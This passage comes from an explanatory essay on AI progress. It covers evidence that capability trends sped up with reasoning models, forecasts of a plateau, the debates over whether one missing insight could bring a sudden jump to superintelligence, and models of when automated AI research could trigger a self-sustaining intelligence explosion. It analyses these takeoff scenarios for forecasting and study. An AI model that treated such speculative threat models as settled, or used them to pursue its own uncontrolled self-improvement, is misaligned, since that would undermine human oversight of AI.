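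R1 is closer to an ablation, because DeepSeek built it from V3, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 139.7. Compute estimates collected in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* imply that the extra training used only about 18% as much compute as V3. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, ten times the compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points, so R1's 6.6-point lead equals roughly a fivefold increase in compute. The comparison is imperfect because V3 had already learned from the output of an earlier version of R1.

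METR's measure of AI ability shows no jump for o1-preview. It tracks a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in programming and related technical work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes and o1-preview 22. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months, which would have given 25 minutes by then. The gain appeared later, when OpenAI's o3 reached 91 minutes in April 2025. The old trend would have given about 50.

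### Whether progress became faster

A jump of six to nine months would matter much less than a lasting doubling of the rate of progress. Epoch AI has tested in several ways whether the rate changed.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected lines to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 90% range of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. In about 90% of random resamplings of the data, two lines fitted better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity.

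Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a speed-up more strictly, by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each one predicts the following months. The curves include a single straight line, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Across the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks, the separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher than non-reasoning models and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data support a speed-up more clearly than a sudden break.

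The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to see.

The three measures that sped up mostly test maths and programming. Developers have worked hardest on these subjects, and computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks without clear right answers may not have sped up as much.

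Like the ECI, METR's figures show faster progress, though the exact size of the speedup is unknown. METR's original study suggested that the doubling time for models' time horizons fell from seven months to about four in 2024, and its January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. METR later lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% to correct an error.

The method can also find speed-ups that aren't there. When *Rosetta Stone* tested its detector on simulated data with steady progress, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, it estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of the paper's twofold threshold. The best reason to believe the speed-up is real is that, by September 2026, the line for reasoning models had kept rising at about 14 points a year for nearly two years.

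### Why the break appears before the first reasoning model

Epoch AI's best estimate for the start of the faster trend is 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. This seems at first to rule out reasoning training as the cause.

But the two lines in that fit have to meet at the break, so the fit can't show a jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the best-fitting pair of connected lines will usually bend before the jump. The later figures show the size of this effect. The reasoning line started 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024 and rose about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

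The April date is therefore about what a jump in September would produce. It is also imprecise, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. The same kind of fit to METR's data puts the break in October 2024.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

Non-reasoning models also began improving faster in 2024. Their best ECI score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. Excluding GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, the rate is still about 9 points a year. Better data or fine-tuning could explain the speedup. Reasoning models could also have contributed indirectly, since developers can train ordinary models on reasoning models' output, as DeepSeek did with V3.

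Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend line includes the effects of every other improvement developers have made since then.

Better pretraining seems unlikely to have caused the faster trend, at least at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi notes that the losses OpenAI has published for its models after pretraining differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. The comparison may be off, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and used only a small amount of test text.

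Increased spending on compute is a more serious rival explanation for the faster trend. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expected that such increases could continue for perhaps a year before reasoning training used as much compute as the largest training runs. After that, compute for reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow. In an Alignment Forum comment, Popst similarly suggests that the speed-up may be temporary, because companies were expanding new methods from a very low base.

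The idea was still important. Before reasoning training worked, nobody had a reason to spend heavily on it, so the idea created a new use for computing power, much as the Transformer did. But if the faster rate came from catching up on neglected spending, it should fall once the spending has caught up. More than a year after o3, the ECI showed no sign of such a slowdown.

AI-assisted research can't explain a change that began in 2024. Popst points out that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. AI may be speeding up research now, though. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. Globaia notes that METR also warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

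### The prediction of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the fast trend could be about to end. New technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. A series of S-curves can look like a single exponential, but that exponential growth would last only as long as new breakthroughs kept arriving.

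They first fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons. Growth on such a curve is fastest at its midpoint, which they placed on 6 June 2025. They then fitted a model with two S-curves:

$$\text{horizon} = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(t)\bigr)$$

Here *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the ability added by reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each ability follows its own S-curve over time *t*. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

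The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 on METR's data, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison heavily favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate the result. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early and recent models equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

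The single curve had failed before it was published. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its midpoint height, so a midpoint in June 2025, when horizons were around 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and was not in the data used to fit the curve, was 289 minutes. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from under two hours to over 20, but by April 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours.

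The two-part forecast is harder to check because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but the ECI offers an indirect test. In the two-part model, reasoning is halfway to its ceiling in June 2026, so further gains from reasoning could at most double the horizon. *Rosetta Stone* found that an AI model's ECI score predicts its horizon fairly well, and its formula equates a doubling of the horizon with about 4.5 ECI points. The record in June 2026 was 162.5, so the two-part model implies a plateau at around 167, apart from any remaining growth in the base models.

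It passed that level within months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, close to the trend for reasoning models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. The trend line gives about 168 for early November, which puts the new record around five months ahead. One model is not enough to establish another acceleration, and 174 is about the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend allowed for. Epoch AI has also adopted a new statistical method for the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so small differences between editions mean little.

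These results are strong evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. Ge and colleagues could reply that their forecast assumed no further breakthroughs, and that one has since occurred. OpenAI's pretraining losses began improving again with GPT-5.3, after the long flat period that Ge and colleagues' model of base ability would predict. But nobody has identified a single idea behind that improvement, and the forecast is almost impossible to refute if any unexplained progress can count as a breakthrough.

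### A leap on one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into unfamiliar, game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. Over the same six months, the record ECI score rose by about 7 points, in line with the trend since 2024.

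The formula behind the ECI shows how both can be true. On a benchmark where α is large, steady gains in ability produce the threshold effect described at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. A curve through their two ARC-AGI-3 results predicts 14% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6 on the index. Opus 5 got 30%, so the curve is only a rough fit, but steady progress in general ability could account for most of the leap.

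An average can also hide jumps in particular skills, so a breakthrough that helped with only a few kinds of task might barely move the overall score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on a maths version of the index but 164 on a software version, where the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The result on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day and with no further training, it scored 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

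## Whether one missing insight could bring a sudden jump to general AI

Reasoning training put AI less than a year ahead of its earlier trend. Some researchers expect a future idea to do far more. They think today's AI lacks something the human brain has, and that whoever finds it could turn an unimpressive program into general AI within months, or even days. Their argument runs roughly like this:

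1. General intelligence rests on a small number of ideas.
2. Today's AI is missing at least one of them.
3. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a program built on the missing idea could soon run on computers everywhere.
4. Finding the idea would therefore bring a sudden jump to general AI.

The point about copying is the weakest. AI Impacts notes that all software is easy to copy, yet new software rarely causes a jump, because it usually replaces something only slightly worse. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but those machines already play music nearly as well. Copying can amplify a jump only if the new program is far better than what people were using.

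### What human evolution suggests

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated this question in 2008, and their exchange was later collected in a book. Yudkowsky relied heavily on human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts, yet humans built cities and spacecraft. A modest change to the brain apparently made an enormous difference to what humans could do, so a modest change to an AI system might also greatly increase its abilities.

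Yudkowsky returned to this argument in 2021, when he debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress. Christiano and AI Impacts both reply that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not the ability to build spacecraft. Early humans may not have been much better than other apes at surviving and reproducing, so useful intelligence could appear suddenly as a by-product. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model more useful than the last, so they should notice a valuable ability while it is still weak.

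People with brains like ours also lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, sees this as evidence of a very general learning ability, since people later invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain. AI Impacts suggests that much of human success may come from language and shared inventions rather than superior individual intelligence, an explanation that fits the long delay at least as well.

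Human evolution may also be better evidence for the importance of more computing power than for a missing idea. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain.

### One core idea or many parts

Hanson thought that a capable mind, like a productive economy, depends on a huge stock of knowledge, skills and tools, and that each new piece usually adds only a little. He began the 2008 debate by imagining a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools until it can outcompete everyone. He then compared it with the inventor Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart also planned to use his group's inventions to speed up its own work. Many of those inventions eventually spread around the world, but his group never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

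Yudkowsky replied that some knowledge is worth far more than its size suggests, because a single insight can make a whole class of problems easier.

Byrnes cites the brain as proof that such an insight remains to be found. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. This algorithm learns to see, talk and do mathematics, and the instructions for building it fit in the genome. Despite decades of research, nobody knows how it works. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach general AI, however much developers scale them up.

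The genome limits how complicated the algorithm can be, but a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that it still has room for, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Each was probably useful by itself, because evolution proceeds by small steps. If so, researchers who had found only some of them would have a weaker or more expensive kind of general AI. Another commenter answers that something can develop gradually and still be useless when half copied. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but a modern one copied piece by piece might not run until the last piece is in place.

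AI Impacts doubts that discovering how intelligence works would cause a jump, even if it turns out to be simple, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are rare. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive by a sudden breakthrough that could have happened years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but only nuclear weapons brought a jump of the kind he predicts. AI Impacts says it would take the argument more seriously if simple inventions caused jumps unusually often, but its survey did not compare simple inventions with complicated ones.

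### Whether weaker versions would come first

Christiano's main argument is economic. An AI system that could do all scientific research would be worth trillions of dollars, but one that could do a tenth of it would also be worth a great deal, so he expects somebody to build and sell that one first. Its success would attract competitors and investors, who would make the easy improvements. By the time anyone had the complete version, slightly worse ones would be common. Byrnes quotes a forecast in which Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

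Christiano agrees that new methods often overtake old ones and then improve faster, but he says they usually start out worse, as cars did compared with horses. In the discussion after the 2021 debate, a critic replied that cars attracted little attention while they were bad, and hardly mattered to anyone who had invested in horses, until they took over.

The example supports both of them, depending on what a forecaster watched. A forecaster who studied only the speed of horses would have been surprised, but one who followed early cars had years of warning. The same was true of transatlantic flight, where the record jumped although aeroplanes had been improving for years.

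Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps, close to the 14% that AI Impacts found for its average trend. His critic objected that such averages aren't very reassuring, because a few rare inventions have most of the impact. This objection is a good reason not to dismiss a sudden jump, but it doesn't make one likely.

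Byrnes replies more specifically that weaker versions will exist but look useless. Language models become capable quickly because they learn to imitate human writing. He expects the next kind of AI to learn from its own experience, more the way AlphaZero learned Go, and so to start with almost nothing. Until it was nearly complete, it would do worse than language models at most tasks, and few people would pay for it or notice it.

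Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive result to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take developers at most about 30 person-years of work over zero to two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes also thinks that training human-level AI could take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to do it.

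The largest language models now use about 10²⁶ FLOP, 5,000 times more than Byrnes's system would need. Even if one of them were as capable as his system, the jump would equal at least three years or so of progress, if efficiency improves fifteenfold a year. Byrnes thinks no language model will ever be as capable, and if he is right, no amount of compute could make up for lacking the new idea.

The most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1* comes from a commenter who accepts that AI may need a new approach. He expects the first working versions to be inefficient and to run on huge clusters of chips. He thinks these versions could do much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also make the new method useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it on human examples. He says a thirty-page guide could explain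 the core of modern language models, but developing them to their current level still took many years of research.

He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. From published Go results, he estimates that such a system needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. If compute grew at its usual rate of fivefold a year, that increase would take two to three and a half years. But if the method needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, a company could rent 300 times as many chips within weeks, so the objection works only if the first versions need a lot of compute.

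The same commenter gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives about a 10% chance that a smaller but still sudden advance brings at least two years of progress at once before AI can do all AI research.

The history of image recognition fits parts of both accounts. Convolutional networks had existed since 1989, so a weaker version came first, but most specialists ignored them until AlexNet. AlexNet only cut the winning error from about 26% to 16%, and a growing field needed three more years of work to match people on that test. Nothing in the AI record resembles the step Byrnes describes, from useless to superhuman with a few dozen person-years of work.

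### How long a new paradigm might take

Some people find the idea of a missing insight reassuring, because it seems to put general AI far in the future. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about another *T*. More precisely, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

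$$P = \frac{t}{T + t}.$$

The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important idea within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within a little over five years. Many people who think language models will become general AI expect that to happen on a similar timeline.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another idea as important as the Transformer. It assumes that we know nothing except how long the current wait has lasted, and it counts only ideas that people later recognised as milestones. Even if an equally important idea arrives soon, it might not be the one that general AI needs. If general AI needs two such ideas, the wait will probably be longer. Still, the calculation shows that "AI needs a new paradigm" does not imply "AI is decades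 away".

Byrnes makes the same distinction, and his rough guess for the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* points out that AI changed enormously over the past 10 or 20 years, which is enough time to invent and refine a new technique.

Cheaper computing could also help. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter estimates that a training run with as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, costs about $200,000. He expects the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let many more researchers experiment at that scale. He puts the chance of general AI within a decade at about 20%, even if current progress stalls. Another commenter asks why a lifetime is the right comparison, since evolution needed far more experience to produce the brain that does the learning.

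Alexander does not expect a sudden jump. He thinks AI companies already have various proposals for new paradigms but won't risk pursuing them while larger language models keep getting better. If those improvements stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried the alternatives, and then progress would resume where it left off. A new paradigm could therefore come soon without putting AI far ahead of its trend.

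### How available computing affects the jump

Alexander also thinks companies would quickly give a promising new idea enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says most of that time went into building up scale that now exists. How this would affect the size of a jump depends on how the idea's benefit changes with compute.

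Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple models. Capability is *C*, the quality of the algorithms is *A*, and training compute is *T*. In the usual model,

$$C = A \cdot T,$$

so doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles capability at any scale. Their alternative is an extreme case of scale dependence:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

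Here better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them. Suppose *A* is 100, in arbitrary units, and a new idea raises it to 10,000:

| Compute when the idea arrives | Capability before | After, usual model | After, scale-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

In the scale-dependent model, an idea that arrives early has no immediate effect but speeds up later progress, because each tenfold increase in compute then raises capability a hundredfold instead of tenfold. If the same idea arrives after the large computers have been built, its full hundredfold benefit comes at once.

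The Transformer falls between the two models, since it helped somewhat at every scale and more at larger ones. On the curves described earlier, its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, worth less than two years of progress. If nobody had thought of it until now, the same curves imply that its advantage at 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 24,000-fold, or nearly four years of progress at fifteenfold a year. This estimate extends the curves about nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it only roughly illustrates how a later discovery can cause a larger jump.

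However, an idea this valuable would be hard to miss for so long. Forethought argues that scale-dependent ideas become easier to discover as compute grows. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Researchers should therefore find most such ideas soon after the ideas become useful, before the potential gain grows large.

The most likely exceptions are ideas that nobody tests on large computer clusters. If Alexander is right that companies avoid new paradigms while language models keep improving, some good ideas could have been tried only in small academic experiments. Even with large clusters available, a new idea might not bring large gains immediately. Such clusters already existed when OpenAI introduced reasoning training, but the larger gains came only with later models.

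Scale dependence might also partly result from what researchers have chosen to work on. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for ideas that help only small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might start looking for such ideas, and progress might not slow as much as the second model implies.

### Whether automated research would find insights faster

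AI systems that did AI research could speed up progress through feedback, without any single great idea. They might also find a missing insight sooner.

Whether the process speeds up or dies out depends on the *return to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why a return of 1 is the threshold. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next improvements are harder to find. If the return is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the difficulty, so the process speeds up.

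The calculation uses the same equation as the speedrun, $\dot{A}/A = R\,A^{-\beta}$, but now research effort *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The return to research is 1/β, and each doubling takes $2^{\beta - 1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next ones take:

| Return to research | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |
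| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |

With a return of 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 27 months. In practice something would stop the process first, but many doublings could happen before then.

#### Why estimates fall on both sides of 1

When progress is steady, researchers can estimate the return by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both grow about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they collect range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to tenfold a year for all stages of training. If research effort still tripled each year, the returns would be about 0.4 and 2.1.

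The speedrun, where β was close to zero, suggests a very high return, but the contestants could use years of other people's published work.

The estimates also can't separate the contributions of researchers and chips, because both have grown quickly. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for work other than final training runs, mostly experiments. If progress came mainly from more experiments, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would help much less than the historical return suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, but its results were inconclusive.

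Progress with a fixed amount of compute may also have been slower than the usual figures imply. Using an earlier version of the Transformer study, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with the 155-fold gain that would have been available at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that slower rate, the compute needed for a given result would have halved every 13 months instead of every seven, and almost all of the smaller gain came from the Transformer itself. Forethought thinks scale dependence could also speed up progress, because much larger computers might make ideas useful that nobody has tried yet.

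#### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They estimate that this requires a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to increase research effort by at least 15%. The condition is

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1,$$

where *r* is the return to research, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. With *r* at 1, *e* must exceed 0.15.

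They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is growth of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

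The 15% is less certain than it looks. The condition simplifies to dividing the growth in research effort (as a natural logarithm) by the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year:

| Yearly growth in research effort | ECI points a year from better algorithms | Effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7 | 15% |
| 3× | 9 | 12% |
| 2× | 7 | 10% |
| 3× | 15 | 7% |

The first row reproduces their assumptions. In the last row, better algorithms account for all recent progress on the index, which can't be right because training compute also grew. The threshold is therefore probably between 10% and 15%, and 9% is not far below it.

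But the 9% is almost certainly too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic works out to at most 4% per point. Feedback has probably not been self-sustaining on average since early 2025, though the average would hide it if the latest models add more per point than earlier ones did, which they may.

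#### What the laboratories report

AI companies' own reports from 2026 show AI contributing more to research each year. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the previous year's models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

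These figures measure activity or parts of the work. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a share can grow 100-fold if it starts close to zero. Anthropic's own assessment found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress. Both can be true because engineers who write code several times faster may still have to wait for experiments and decide which results to believe.

#### Small improvements or new insights

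Automated research might also speed up small improvements much more than insights, because AI systems do best when they can quickly check whether a change worked. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, but testing a new network design may require a large training run.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two parts, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other part. METR's tests showed that AI agents in the speedrun found easy improvements early and then ran out.

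The burst could still lead to something larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might happen to find a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Byrnes thinks language models will remain ordinary research tools and that people will find the missing idea. He adds that it would matter little to him if AI found it, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

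### What evidence would favour each side

Byrnes's forecast is hard to test in advance because he expects the next paradigm to stay obscure until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. Several quiet years would therefore be only slight evidence against it. His claim about language models is easier to test. He says they will never, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If one did, the main reason for expecting a missing insight would be gone.

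The case for a sudden jump would be much stronger if a small group used little compute to build a different kind of system that beat the best language models at many unrelated tasks. Winning at one game would not be enough, since AlphaGo did that. An ablation would also need to trace most of the gain to a single change. If language models stalled for a long time despite rising budgets, that would be weaker evidence, because it would suggest that something is missing without showing that one idea could supply it.

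Christiano's view would gain support if a new approach spent years as a useful but inferior product, or if developers gradually added its parts to language models. Companies' large existing investments in imperfect AI are already some evidence for his view. One of Byrnes's critics thinks this evidence should double the odds of gradual progress relative to a sudden jump, which would not change the mind of anyone who started out confident.

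The most informative test of feedback from automated research would be a period when companies stopped adding staff and chips. If AI progress kept getting faster anyway, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. Companies are unlikely to run that test on purpose, so Cunningham and colleagues ask them instead to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also want a controlled trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output, the number they most need for their calculation.
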